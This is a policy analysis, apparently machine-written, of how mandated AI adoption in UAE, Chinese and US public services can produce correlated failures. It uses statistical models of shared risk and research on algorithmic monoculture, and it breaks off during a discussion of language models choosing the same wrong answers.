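# Mandated rapid AI adoption in public services and the risk of correlated failure

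## What a deployment mandate is and how public services fail together

A deployment mandate is an order from a higher authority requiring public bodies to adopt a system, usually with a deadline or a target. A government that can issue such orders can put one automated system into every ministry, province or city within months. Elsewhere, adoption is fragmented because states, cities or agencies choose their own systems and timing. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now entering public services in both ways. Does a country that adopts a system everywhere at once find and repair its faults sooner, or does it suffer larger failures that occur everywhere at the same time?

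In December 2021, residents of the Chinese city of Xi'an lost access to the phone code they needed to enter most public and private venues because too many people had opened the app at once, according to Sixth Tone's *Xi’an Residents Report Health App Crashes Amid Virus Surge* (2021). In Australia, a national welfare scheme known as Robodebt treated people's yearly earnings as if they had arrived in equal fortnightly amounts and demanded money back from those who could not disprove the result. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found this method neither accurate nor lawful. AI caused neither failure, but an AI system that a whole city or country must use could fail in either way.

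### Four meanings of "top-down"

People who call a rollout "top-down" may mean that a higher authority decided on it, that everyone got the same design, that it spread fast, or that the public could not avoid it. These features often occur together, but they affect safety differently. A shared design can make one fault appear in many places. Speed leaves less time to notice the fault before it reaches the next place. Compulsory use, where people must go through the system to get a service or enter a place, prevents them from avoiding the fault. Who decided matters mostly because the same authority may be able to order a repair or a halt.

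Fu, Shumate and Contractor, in *Organizational and Individual Innovation Decisions in an Interorganizational System*, surveyed government health workers across 1,849 state health agencies in Bihar, India, and distinguished people who adopt a tool on behalf of an organisation from people who choose whether to use it in their own work. An order can therefore require a ministry to adopt a tool that its caseworkers choose not to use. Funding can also have much the same effect as an order. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, describe how US federal funding after the September 11 attacks spurred local police departments to develop surveillance programmes that nobody had ordered them to build.

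The table compares three cases involving conventional software rather than AI. Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

| Case | Who decided to adopt | Design | Speed | Could people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's health codes, 2020 | Cities and provinces | Many local versions | Weeks | Hardly, where venues demanded a code |
| Germany's Corona-Warn-App, 2020 | National government | One app | About 50 days to build | Yes |
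| Medicaid eligibility systems | Each US state | Custom systems, many from one contractor | Years | No, if they wanted the benefit |

China combined compulsory use of health codes with local designs. The city of Hangzhou launched its code on 11 February 2020, and within two weeks seven provinces and municipalities were promoting it while others built their own versions, according to China Daily. The South China Morning Post reported in 2020 that some people had to scan several codes from different providers at a single location. In low-risk areas, checks were compulsory only at key locations and for key personnel, according to the National Health Commission's *China's health authorities urge universal health code recognition* (2020).

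Germany did nearly the reverse. Its national public health institute commissioned one app for the whole country, and *Country Spotlight* (Eigen, 2020) describes its use as completely voluntary. According to Deutsche Telekom's *Programmed in less than 50 Days*, the developers still needed only 50 days, and people had downloaded the app more than six million times soon after its release.

The American case shows how a dominant supplier can emerge without a mandate to use it. At least 25 states have hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run the systems that control access to benefits such as Medicaid, as NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* reported in July 2026. Deloitte says that the states own these systems and that each follows its own state's specifications. That is fair up to a point, but KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can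 Cost Millions* found that Tennessee's system reused components of Georgia's.

### What it means to fail together

Failures in different places are correlated when they coincide more often than they would if each place failed independently. Suppose ten provinces each have a system that breaks down on one day in a hundred. If the breakdowns are independent, at least one province has a breakdown on roughly one day in ten, and all ten almost never have one on the same day. If all ten depend on one system with the same reliability, they all have a breakdown together on about one day in a hundred. The average number of breakdowns is the same in both cases, but when all ten provinces fail at once, no neighbour has staff to lend, and the courts and help desks face ten provinces' complaints at the same time.

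Correlation also matters to an individual who can apply to several places. In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues that trying another place then protects people far less than they would expect, because the same person may meet the same mistake everywhere. Many public services give people only one place to apply, so the larger worry there is that many places will harm people at the same time.

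*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that a claim that models agree too much depends on what the researcher counts as independence and on which models and test items the researcher includes. Some shared errors are to be expected because hard questions are hard for most models. Similarly, every hospital booking system in a country may slow down during an epidemic even if no two of them share any code. Anyone who blames a shared design has to show that the systems slowed down together more than the epidemic alone would explain.

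A common cause is a single fault that disables or corrupts many services at once, such as a wrong rule, a bad update or a lost data centre. The concept comes from reliability engineering. The International Electrotechnical Commission includes it in its standard vocabulary and notes that common causes make redundancy less effective. For example, a backup server doesn't help if it runs the same faulty update as the main one.

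Public services fail together in four main ways. The simplest is overload, when too many people use one system at once. The system may collapse even if its software works as designed. Sometimes the government causes the rush, as in Xi'an, where Teng (2022) reported that the authorities had suddenly ordered tests for millions of residents.

A wrong rule applied to everyone is harder to notice than an outage, because the system stays up and the letters go out on time. Every office gives the same wrong answer, as happened with Robodebt.

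Services can also stop together when they lose a shared dependency. A tax office and a hospital may have no rule, supplier or minister in common and still need the same data centre, login service or network link.

Finally, a model can make the same mistake in every office that uses it. This kind of failure is specific to systems that learn from data, and buying from several suppliers only partly removes it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different language models also tend to err together, more so when they are larger or made by the same company.

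People usually notice overload or a lost dependency within minutes, because the service visibly stops working. A wrong rule or a model's repeated mistake can continue for months while monitoring dashboards show no problem. Detection time is the time from a fault's first harm until someone able to raise an alarm recognises it. Correction time runs from that recognition until the system stops causing the harm. A fault can continue long after it is detected, as Robodebt did for almost three years after drawing heavy public criticism.

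### Two hypotheses about scale

One hypothesis is that rare faults are easier to notice and fix in a large system. If a fault affects one application in 100,000, an office that handles 20,000 applications a year will see it about once in five years and may well dismiss it as a clerical error. A national system that handles 20 million will produce about 200 cases a year, enough for somebody to see a pattern. The centre can then fix the fault once for everyone.

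Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give a related reason in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. When one algorithm determines all the outcomes, an investigator can trace discrimination directly to it, whereas with many algorithms the outcome depends on how they interact. Medicaid in the United States, where systems differ between states, lends the hypothesis some support. Deloitte told KFF Health News that it handles problems state by state because the systems are custom-built and a fix requested by one state is unlikely to be relevant to others. If two states do share a fault, each may have to find it and pay to fix it separately.

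The rival hypothesis is that large-scale adoption spreads a fault before anyone understands it. Levy and colleagues note that algorithms replicate a way of deciding, along with any flaws, across contexts and over time. US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made a political version of this argument in a 1932 dissent, which described a state as a laboratory that could try social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country" (Teaching American History, *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*). On this view, fragmented adoption keeps accidents small and lets other places learn from them.

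Fragmentation may also help a society learn. Hedden and Raghavan modelled people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, early bad luck can lead the whole population to abandon the better option permanently. If separate groups keep separate records, at least one group is more likely to stay with the better option, and over a long enough period society identifies it more often.

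The result assumes that the shared algorithm is no better than each of those it replaces. In a hiring version of the model, a shared system that pooled everyone's initial information produced better hires than separate systems and roughly matched them on learning. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Part of their defence does not carry over to welfare. It relies on a fixed number of jobs going to somebody whichever algorithm employers use, whereas nobody receives a benefit that an office wrongly refuses.

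Governments don't learn automatically under either arrangement. A state can copy its neighbours' findings without running its own trials, so each has some reason to let the others go first. Central governments can misread their own trials. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) studied the country's policy experiments since 1980 and found that most took place in favourably selected places and that local politicians put in effort that nobody could repeat in the national rollout. The central government did not fully allow for either when it interpreted the results.

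The two hypotheses can both be true of the same system. A national rollout may well expose a fault sooner than a trial in one province would, and still do more damage first. If a fault harms a steady share of users every day, a system in twenty provinces of equal size must be repaired twenty times as fast after the first harm as a system in one of them to keep the total harm the same. Whether that is realistic depends on the kind of fault and on how readily the people in charge listen to complaints. A crash might be repaired that much faster, but a wrong rule that looks like normal business probably would not.

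### From fixed rules to AI agents

The systems fall into four broad types. Fixed rules are formulas written by people, such as an income limit for a benefit. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone with access can read the formula. Statistical risk scores use patterns that a computer finds in past cases to estimate, for instance, how likely a new claim is to be fraudulent. Officials don't choose the exact weights, and may be unable to explain them when the model is complicated. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, observes that rules suit many kinds of eligibility screening, while learned models are better at finding patterns and so are used in fraud detection.

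Language models learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. They can answer a citizen's question or summarise a file. However, two people who describe the same situation in different words may get different answers, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. AI agents are language models with access to other software. They can open a record, fill in a form and send a letter as one task, possibly before anyone has looked at the first step.

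These borders are blurry in practice. Levy and colleagues recount that an expert panel New York City convened in 2018 to advise on automated decision systems spent months unable to agree on what counted as one, or whether an Excel spreadsheet did. Officials may also exaggerate how mysterious a system is when it suits them. When Stanford Medical Center's vaccine plan put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff, personnel blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it had followed the rules they gave it.

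Failures in systems without AI are still relevant, though more so for some forms of failure than others. Overload and the loss of a data centre do not depend on what the software computes, so evidence about them applies to AI almost unchanged. A wrong rule closely resembles a bad model update that reaches every office overnight. Zajko goes further and argues that the main problems of AI in welfare, such as opaque decisions and a standing suspicion of claimants, are ones scholars described long before the current technology.

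That seems right about institutions but less right about detection. A lawyer can find the flaw in an averaging formula by reading it, but a language model has no such formula to read, and its mistakes may come and go with the wording of a request. Older cases therefore probably understate how long an AI fault can go unnoticed. We can also learn very little from them about failures in which one model repeats the same mistake everywhere. Experiments on the models themselves provide better evidence about those.

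### Why the known cases cannot give failure rates

Most of what we know about failures of automated government comes from systems that failed badly enough for someone to investigate. A benefits system that works tolerably for ten years leaves no comparable record. Zajko notes that the Netherlands became one of the best-documented digital welfare states largely because of reporting after a scandal. Robodebt was the subject of a royal commission and of the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which drew on thousands of documents and more than 40 witnesses.

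Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all the systems in use, including the unremarkable ones, and no such count exists. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, with evidence up to 2025, found few updated reports on what became of earlier pilots or of systems already in operation. Existing inventories differ depending on how they were compiled. In a European Commission collection of nearly 1,500 government uses of AI, 58% were still in planning, development or pilot stages. A Latin American database listed 70% as already implemented, probably because its compilers used public information, which is less likely to mention projects that have barely begun.

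The selection may also bias the comparison between mandated and fragmented adoption, though it is hard to say in which direction. Mandates may look worse than they are because a single national failure makes headlines and leads to an inquiry, while the same number of wrong refusals spread over thirty states may never be counted together. But a government strong enough to impose a system everywhere may also be strong enough to keep its failures out of the news, which would make mandates look better.

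## How governments are ordering AI adoption

In 2025 and 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), China and the United States all instructed public bodies on adopting AI. The UAE set a percentage target and a deadline. China's central authorities set neither and focused on who may build and run a model. The US government told agencies to use more AI under a common set of safeguards, and later ordered them to connect many of their services to one national website. These choices affect how far a fault can spread and who can stop it.

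### The parts of a mandate

A target sets how much adoption an authority wants, often as a percentage, and its effects depend on what the percentage counts. If every service counts equally, an agency can automate half of its services by starting with parking permits and room bookings and leaving disability claims alone. That order may be sensible, but it makes the rollout look more advanced than it is. If the target counts transactions, the agency has a reason to start with its busiest services, where a fault would affect the most people.

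A deadline sets the pace of adoption. For example, a ministry required to convert half of its 200 services to AI in two years would have to convert about one a week. If the converted services all use the same faulty component and staff take six months to notice the fault, the ministry will have added the component to about 25 more services by then.

Some authorities also rank or assess agencies on their progress. An official whose career depends on speed has a reason to play down a fault, particularly if reporting it would stop the work. This pressure can delay detection even when everyone is honest, because a manager may want another month of data before reporting a problem.

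Agencies may also have to use a common platform (shared computing power, software or data) and train their staff. Training can help staff recognise wrong outputs, though a course may cover only how to operate the tool.

The rules on who chooses a model also determine who can stop using it. A county that picked its own supplier can switch when the model gives bad answers, if its contract and budget allow, but a county that uses its province's model has to persuade the province to change it.

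### The UAE's two-year target

In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the government would move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The aim is "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

The government will assess ministers, directors general and agencies during those two years. The announced criteria are ability to adopt the change, speed, understanding of the technology and skill with AI tools. They do not include error rates or complaints. A minister who paused a service for three months to investigate odd decisions would probably receive a lower rating.

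Under the plan, ministries will adopt agents in phases, with continuous assessment of performance and impact before the wider rollout. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a guide to digital projects that emphasises feasibility studies and pilots. However, the announcement does not specify a level of errors that would require the next phase to be delayed.

In May the Cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. The list covers services for citizens, residents and businesses, as well as general public services, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. These categories are too broad to show much about which decisions the agents will make first.

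Every ministry and federal agency must also form a team, led by its minister or chief, to carry out the change. The teams set targets and choose the indicators for evaluating the result, so ministers who are themselves assessed on speed oversee how success is measured. An outside evaluator would have less to lose from finding mistakes. Letting each team choose its own indicators does have an advantage, because a health ministry and a tax office need to look for different mistakes.

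The government launched its first four agents at a national retreat for more than 400 ministers, officials and media representatives. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes what each does:

- The procurement agent helps purchasing teams find suppliers and speeds up their procedures.
- The tax auditing agent supports data verification and tax reviews.
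- The "customer happiness" agent finds information for staff who deal with the public.
- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians solve problems.

The systems described are mostly assistants to employees and do not make decisions autonomously. That lowers the immediate risk, because an employee can still catch a bad answer. It also limits what the government can learn from the first phase about agents that act without someone checking each step. The tax agent probably needs the closest monitoring. If it repeatedly misread one kind of invoice, many businesses could receive assessments with the same error, and the letters would look like ordinary enforcement.

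Federal bodies will share much of their underlying service design and data. The April meeting approved a single model for designing government services to replace "fragmented approaches". It also approved policies that make digital records the official source of core data and let agencies share information that the government has collected once. A correction or a mistake in someone's record could then reach every agency that relies on it. Aldane reports in *UAE creates dedicated AI and data authority* that the government went further in June, with a plan for an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority that would bring public data, AI and other digital functions into one national body.

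Ministries keep their own implementation teams and indicators. The 50% target applies to the federal government and not to the governments of the seven emirates, although the data-sharing policy also covers local bodies. The announcements do not name the models the agents use or say whether a ministry may choose a different one.

A task force under Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, is driving the project, and Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees it. They could presumably delay a phase, and the Cabinet, which ordered the rollout, can stop it. Correction could therefore be very fast once they accept that something is wrong. However, their job is to meet the target, and the announcements give no independent body the power to halt a phase.

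### China's rush to DeepSeek and the guidelines that followed

China's local governments adopted DeepSeek's AI models before the central government told them to. The Chinese company released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a count by the think tank Zhiding that 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March. The central government had not announced whether it would adopt the model itself.

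These governments used the model for different things. Guiyang, a provincial capital, put it into a chatbot for routine questions, a telephone hotline and an emergency dispatch system that could recommend first aid. Beijing offered businesses an "AI civil servant" to consult about registration and forms. Shenzhen's government told residents it had rigorously tested the model and would keep a professional team available around the clock.

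The governments made 72 separate decisions but converged on one company's model. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so a city can run a copy on its own servers. Separate copies give some protection against outages, since a power cut in Guiyang would not stop Shenzhen's copy. They give little protection against a mistake the model learned in training, because both cities' copies would contain it.

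Thome found no widespread reports of failures in these government services by late March 2025. That is weak evidence of safety, since most of the systems were only weeks old. Private users of DeepSeek were already getting messages that the server was busy, and attackers had flooded the service with traffic. Unlike an overload, wrong advice from a hotline could easily have gone unnoticed for more than two months.

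In October 2025 China's internet regulator and economic planning commission set out how they wanted governments to adopt AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) list 13 possible uses, including answering questions, drafting documents, assisting law enforcement and warning of disasters. Departments may choose among them according to local conditions, and the guidelines contain no percentage or deadline. For common tasks such as answering questions, departments should use only models that have been tested on the market and filed with the regulator.

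The guidelines are much more directive about where models should run:

- Provinces and suitable central departments may run models centrally and offer them to the bodies below them.
- Prefectures, the level below provinces, deploy AI under their province's unified requirements.
- Counties and lower levels should in principle use the same models and computing resources as the government above them, and should not build their own.

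The regulator wants one jurisdiction to build a system and many to reuse it. It also wants each province to have a single platform and a single register of its models, computing power and datasets. Such a register could help officials correct faults considerably faster, because when they discover a faulty model they can look up who else is using it.

The authorities treat fragmentation itself as a danger, and they intend unified management and technical safeguards to prevent the "safety and security risks" it creates (the Chinese word covers both accidents and attacks). The guidelines don't include the reasoning, but it is easy to infer. A county with two technicians will struggle to defend a model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. It may also be slow to install updates or to notice that staff are entering state secrets.

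That is a good argument about how often failures will occur. If a hundred counties each run a poorly defended model, an attacker will probably get into at least one. If they all share the province's well-defended model, a break-in is less likely, but a single one may expose all hundred. Which arrangement is safer depends on how much better the province's defences are and whether its staff can isolate one county from the rest.

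The provincial boundary limits some failures. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments and roughly 2,800 counties. If every province ran its own platform, a bad update to one would reach about 90 counties on average and leave the rest unaffected. The boundary would help less if most provinces used the same underlying model. The guidelines also encourage national ministries to train common models for specialised government work, which would cross provincial lines.

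The same document also sets safeguards. AI is to have a "supportive" role. Interfaces must warn users of the model's limitations, and departments must label its output. Before launch, departments should test the model's outputs and look for vulnerabilities. Afterwards, they should monitor its accuracy, collect user feedback and report incidents.

For services to the public, departments must have a system for reviewing content. The methods include human review, automatic checks as the model produces text, and cross-checking by several models. Departments are to adopt these measures reasonably and according to their technical capabilities, which leaves them some discretion. A busy county office might therefore decide that reviewing a sample of answers is enough. Different models also tend to make the same errors, so cross-checking is not fully independent.

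The guidelines also warn against "forced or ineffective usage", blind pursuit of technological leadership and building systems without prior review. This warning seems aimed mainly at superiors who impose pointless apps on junior staff, since it refers to rules on reducing burdens on grassroots officials. It could still help residents if it made local leaders less eager to remove staffed service counters. But it may have little force, because the same guidelines tell departments to accelerate improvements and promote successful examples.

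On paper, a Chinese county shares its model, computing resources and security rules with its province, but keeps some choice over what to use the model for and how to review the results. It can probably withdraw a chatbot from its own website, but it can't repair the underlying model. Provinces and central regulators have the authority to intervene more widely. The guidelines require emergency plans and the correction of hazards, but they don't set out an explicit procedure for suspending a shared model or specify what level of harm would trigger a suspension.

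### Federal rules and America.gov in the United States

The US government began with general rules for its agencies. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal management, issued two memoranda on AI. In M-25-21, OMB told agencies to remove barriers to adoption and appoint chief AI officers, and it told larger agencies to publish a strategy. In M-25-22, which covers purchasing, it told agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor. Neither memorandum required agencies to automate a particular share of their services.

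M-25-21 added safeguards for high-impact uses, where an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies had to test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects and monitor them in operation. They also had to train operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to put these practices in place. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not comply, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

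This is a clearer instruction to stop than anything in the UAE's announcements or China's guidelines. But chief AI officers were also responsible for promoting AI, so the person who could waive a safeguard had a stake in adoption. The rule also applies to each agency separately. Suppose four departments use the same model and one discovers that it confuses people with similar foreign names. That department may have to stop using the model, while the other three continue until they learn of the problem.

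Agencies can choose among AI suppliers, but the White House and central purchasers influence their choices. A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that agencies buy to follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, has offered agencies AI services at almost no cost. Like the federal grants for police surveillance, very low prices can lead many agencies to adopt the same products without a mandate.

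America.gov is closer to a deployment mandate. President Trump launched the site on 29 September 2026 and signed an order to make it the single online entry point for many federal services, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026). Visitors type a question, and a chatbot answers from about 29,000 government websites. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, said it uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. FedScoop reported that it was unclear how the government had procured them.

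Robles's *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (2026) reports that the order requires agencies to integrate many of their services with America.gov. The requirement covers services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service and the services of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. The order rules out a central system of records about Americans but still routes sign-in for these services through one shared identity service, Login.gov (Bureaucracy Times, *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't*, 2026). Even if agencies keep their own files, a Login.gov failure could make all of these services unreachable online.

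Login.gov is conventional software rather than AI. In August 2026, Vought (2026) complained in *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* that agencies had adopted inconsistent identity systems, and directed them to offer Login.gov. Agencies have two years to add it to the websites the mandate covers and may keep commercial alternatives alongside it, according to Nextgov's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (2026). Those alternatives could be a fallback if agencies keep them working.

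America.gov currently answers questions and directs people to the right service. FedScoop reported that the government plans to let people complete and track some processes on the site from 2027. Agencies and the states that run their own benefit systems still make the decisions behind it, and changing those systems would be a much larger job. Robles (2026) reports in *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* that former government technology leaders called in October for changes to the systems that determine eligibility and enrol people in federal and state programmes.

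A chatbot that only gives guidance may fall outside the high-impact rules, because an agency still makes the formal decision. But if it wrongly tells a widow that she doesn't qualify for a survivor's benefit, she may never apply. She would then have no refusal to appeal, and the agency would have no case to review. Errors like this could take longer to detect than wrongful refusals, even on a site with millions of visitors.

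Correction, by contrast, could be quick. Gebbia said that changes to government websites would be available to America.gov immediately, but the site may store answers for up to two hours, so some people could briefly receive an outdated answer after a correction. On launch day the Associated Press saw answers to politically sensitive questions change within moments, and the site then declined subjects it had first answered, according to Geo News' *The state's new operating system* (2026), an opinion article. Language models can vary their answers without any intervention, so staff may not have caused the change. If they did, they altered within minutes what the whole country could learn from the site, and they could remove a dangerous answer or a correct one just as fast.

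The president can revoke the order, and the agencies running America.gov can presumably take the chatbot offline. It is less clear what an individual agency can do if it thinks connecting a service would be unsafe. OMB's implementation memo, due by late December 2026, would be the obvious place to allow a delay.

### Announced targets and measured use

The plans are much larger than the deployments that the three governments or outside observers have documented.

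| Country | Announced | Documented |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Agents in half of federal sectors, services and operations by spring 2028 | Four agents launched in 2026 |
| China | Counties to reuse higher-level models; no national percentage | 72 provincial and city governments using DeepSeek by early March 2025 |
| United States | Benefit applications through America.gov from early 2027 and most passport applications by the end of that year | A chatbot that answers questions and gives directions |

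Even the documented figures measure different things. In the Chinese count, a city is one deployment whether it has a single chatbot or a model in every office. The count also predates the October guidelines, so it doesn't show whether counties have since given up their own models. The UAE's four agents might handle a few hundred cases a month or most of the government's purchasing.

The UAE retreat produced usage figures, but they came from ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. Its chief executive said that employees had 3,000 active models supporting daily tasks and that use of agentic AI had reached 80% over the previous 90 days. The figures suggest that staff at a large state company will take up agents quickly. They don't cover how often the agents made errors or how long those errors went unnoticed.

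*Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov* (Kelly, 2026) describes Google's work on the site as helping 100 million people reach federal services faster. Google published that figure on launch day, so it can only be a goal. To compare the safety of government AI programmes, researchers would need each government to publish how many decisions its systems influence, how many of those it later reverses, and when each serious fault began, was discovered and ended.

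## How shared models and systems make errors coincide

In the earlier example of ten provinces, sharing one system left the average number of breakdowns unchanged but made them coincide. A short formula gives the size of this effect for any number of offices.

### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose N offices each have a probability p of failing on a given day. If an office counts as 1 when it fails and 0 when it works, its average count is p, and adding the averages gives Np expected failures. Adding averages doesn't require the failures to be independent, so the expected number is Np however much the offices share.

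The variance, which measures how widely the daily number swings around its average, does depend on sharing. A single office's count has a variance of p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between any two offices, which is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the total is the sum of the N individual variances plus a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of offices:

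Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Because the formula multiplies ρ by N − 1, even a small correlation matters when there are many offices. With 100 offices, a correlation of 0.01 almost doubles the variance.

If each of the 100 offices has a 2% chance of failing on any day, an average of two fail per day, whether they fail independently or share one system. If they fail independently, ten or more fail on the same day about 3 days in 100,000, or roughly once in eighty years. If they all share one system, all 100 fail together on 2% of days, about seven times a year, and none fail on the other days.

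### When simultaneous failures do more harm

If the harm from each failure simply adds up, independent offices and offices that share one system have the same expected harm. If harm instead grows with the square of the number of offices failing, ten simultaneous failures do a hundred times as much harm as one. The expected harm is then the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its average. This is 1.96 + 4 = 5.96 for independent offices and 196 + 4 = 200 for offices that share one system, or about 34 times as much.

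The square is only a convenient assumption. In practice, harm grows faster than the number of failures mainly because spare capacity is limited. Suppose neighbouring offices and temporary staff can together cover for five failed offices. If failures are independent, an average of about 0.02 offices a day have no cover. If all the offices share one system, 95 have no cover on 2% of days, which averages 1.9 a day, or about ninety times as many, although the average number of failures is the same.

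Helplines, courts and fallbacks (other ways to get the service, such as paper forms) all have limits of this kind. A tribunal that can hear fifty appeals a week can handle the mistakes made in an ordinary week. If it receives five thousand appeals at once, the last claimants wait almost two years, and some may lose their homes in the meantime.

Some harms grow only in proportion to the number of failures. If a website failure delays someone's fishing licence by a day, that person loses one day however many other people are waiting. The same is roughly true of a small overcharge that the office refunds automatically. Harm can even grow more slowly than the number of failures, because a government might compensate 100,000 people automatically after a scandal but make ten people each fight their own case.

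### When offices share only part of the risk

Separate offices usually share something that can fail. Suppose a tenth of each office's 2% daily risk of failure comes from a common cause, such as a shared login service, and the rest comes from unrelated local faults. All 100 offices then fail together on 0.2% of days, or one day in 500. Improving the local systems would not prevent this.

The table compares this case with three others, including one in which each of ten provinces runs a separate system for its ten offices. Expected harm again grows with the square of the number of offices that fail.

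| Arrangement of 100 offices | Average failures per day | Expected harm | Days when ten or more fail | Days when all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 5.96 | 0.003% | Practically none |
| Ten provincial systems | 2 | 23.6 | 18% | Practically none |
| A tenth of the risk shared | 2 | 25.0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One system | 2 | 200 | 2% | 2% |

When offices share a tenth of their risk, expected harm is about four times as high as when they fail independently. The provincial systems produce nearly the same expected harm, but through frequent failures of ten offices at a time. The average correlation between offices is just under 0.1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. A country that can cope with ten failed offices but not with a hundred should prefer the provincial systems.

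These comparisons assume that every system is equally reliable. A shared system could be more reliable than the ones it replaces, because the centre can afford more engineers and more testing. The shared system would have to fail on only 0.06% of days, instead of 2%, to bring expected harm down to 5.96. If harm simply adds up, any improvement in reliability would justify sharing.

### How a more accurate algorithm can worsen decisions

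Sharing an algorithm can also lower the quality of decisions even when it works properly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rely on its own human evaluator, who ranks the candidates independently and imperfectly, or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

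When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the second name on the shared list. If it had its own list, it would get its first choice whenever the two lists had different names at the top. In several standard models of imperfect rankings, that first choice is better on average than the second name on an equally accurate shared list. An algorithm that is only slightly more accurate than the evaluators doesn't make up for losing this independent assessment.

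Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under these conditions, there is always some more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people overall if both kept their human evaluators. Part of the reason is that a firm with a more accurate ranking takes a stronger candidate and leaves a weaker pool for its competitor, which neither firm has a reason to take into account.

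The theorem doesn't show that most shared algorithms have this effect, and a sufficiently accurate one would improve hiring overall. Hedden and Raghavan add that the loss is modest in this model, citing a more general result that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach when they choose for themselves. That limit depends on firms being free to look for independent information when it would benefit them, and an agency under a deployment mandate may not have that freedom.

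The hiring model fits benefits offices poorly because they don't compete for claimants as employers compete for staff, but its point about independent assessment applies to appeals. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the second firm to a hiring committee that can either take the runner-up from its first meeting or meet again and rank everyone afresh. A claimant who appeals wants the equivalent of the second meeting. If the appeals body uses the same AI model as the office that refused the claim, the claimant may just get the first decision again.

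### Sharing data and base models

Agencies can use different systems that share some parts, as some American states with a common supplier do. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how much failures coincide by dividing the rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected by chance. If two systems each fail 10% of people independently, both will fail 1% of people. If both actually fail 4% of people, the measure is 4.

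The researchers trained models on three datasets common in algorithmic fairness research. When the models shared training data, they consistently failed the same people more often. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an auditor who compares only group averages could miss much of it.

Bommasani and colleagues found that building on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, did not always make failures more alike. Failures were more similar when developers left the model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer than when they adjusted the whole model. A hundred counties that use one model exactly as supplied may therefore fail in more similar ways than counties that each adapt it. But the models in the study were much smaller than today's, and few counties have the staff to adapt a large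 model safely.

Training a second model on the same data helps with some shared mistakes but not others. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* explains, a model may get a case wrong because of random choices made during training, and another run may get it right. But if the data include nobody like the claimant, every model trained on them is likely to get the case wrong. Suppose one person in 1,000 has an unusual family arrangement. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including none of these people, and a sample of 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. More data may help them more than any number of extra models.

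### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, measured how often different language models make the same mistakes. It used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. HuggingFace's had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. Two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right, so the researchers looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

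When both models in a pair answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One pair on Helm, with one model from Google and the other from the company Writer, had no publicly stated connection. On about 22% of the questions, both models were wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to nearly all of these.

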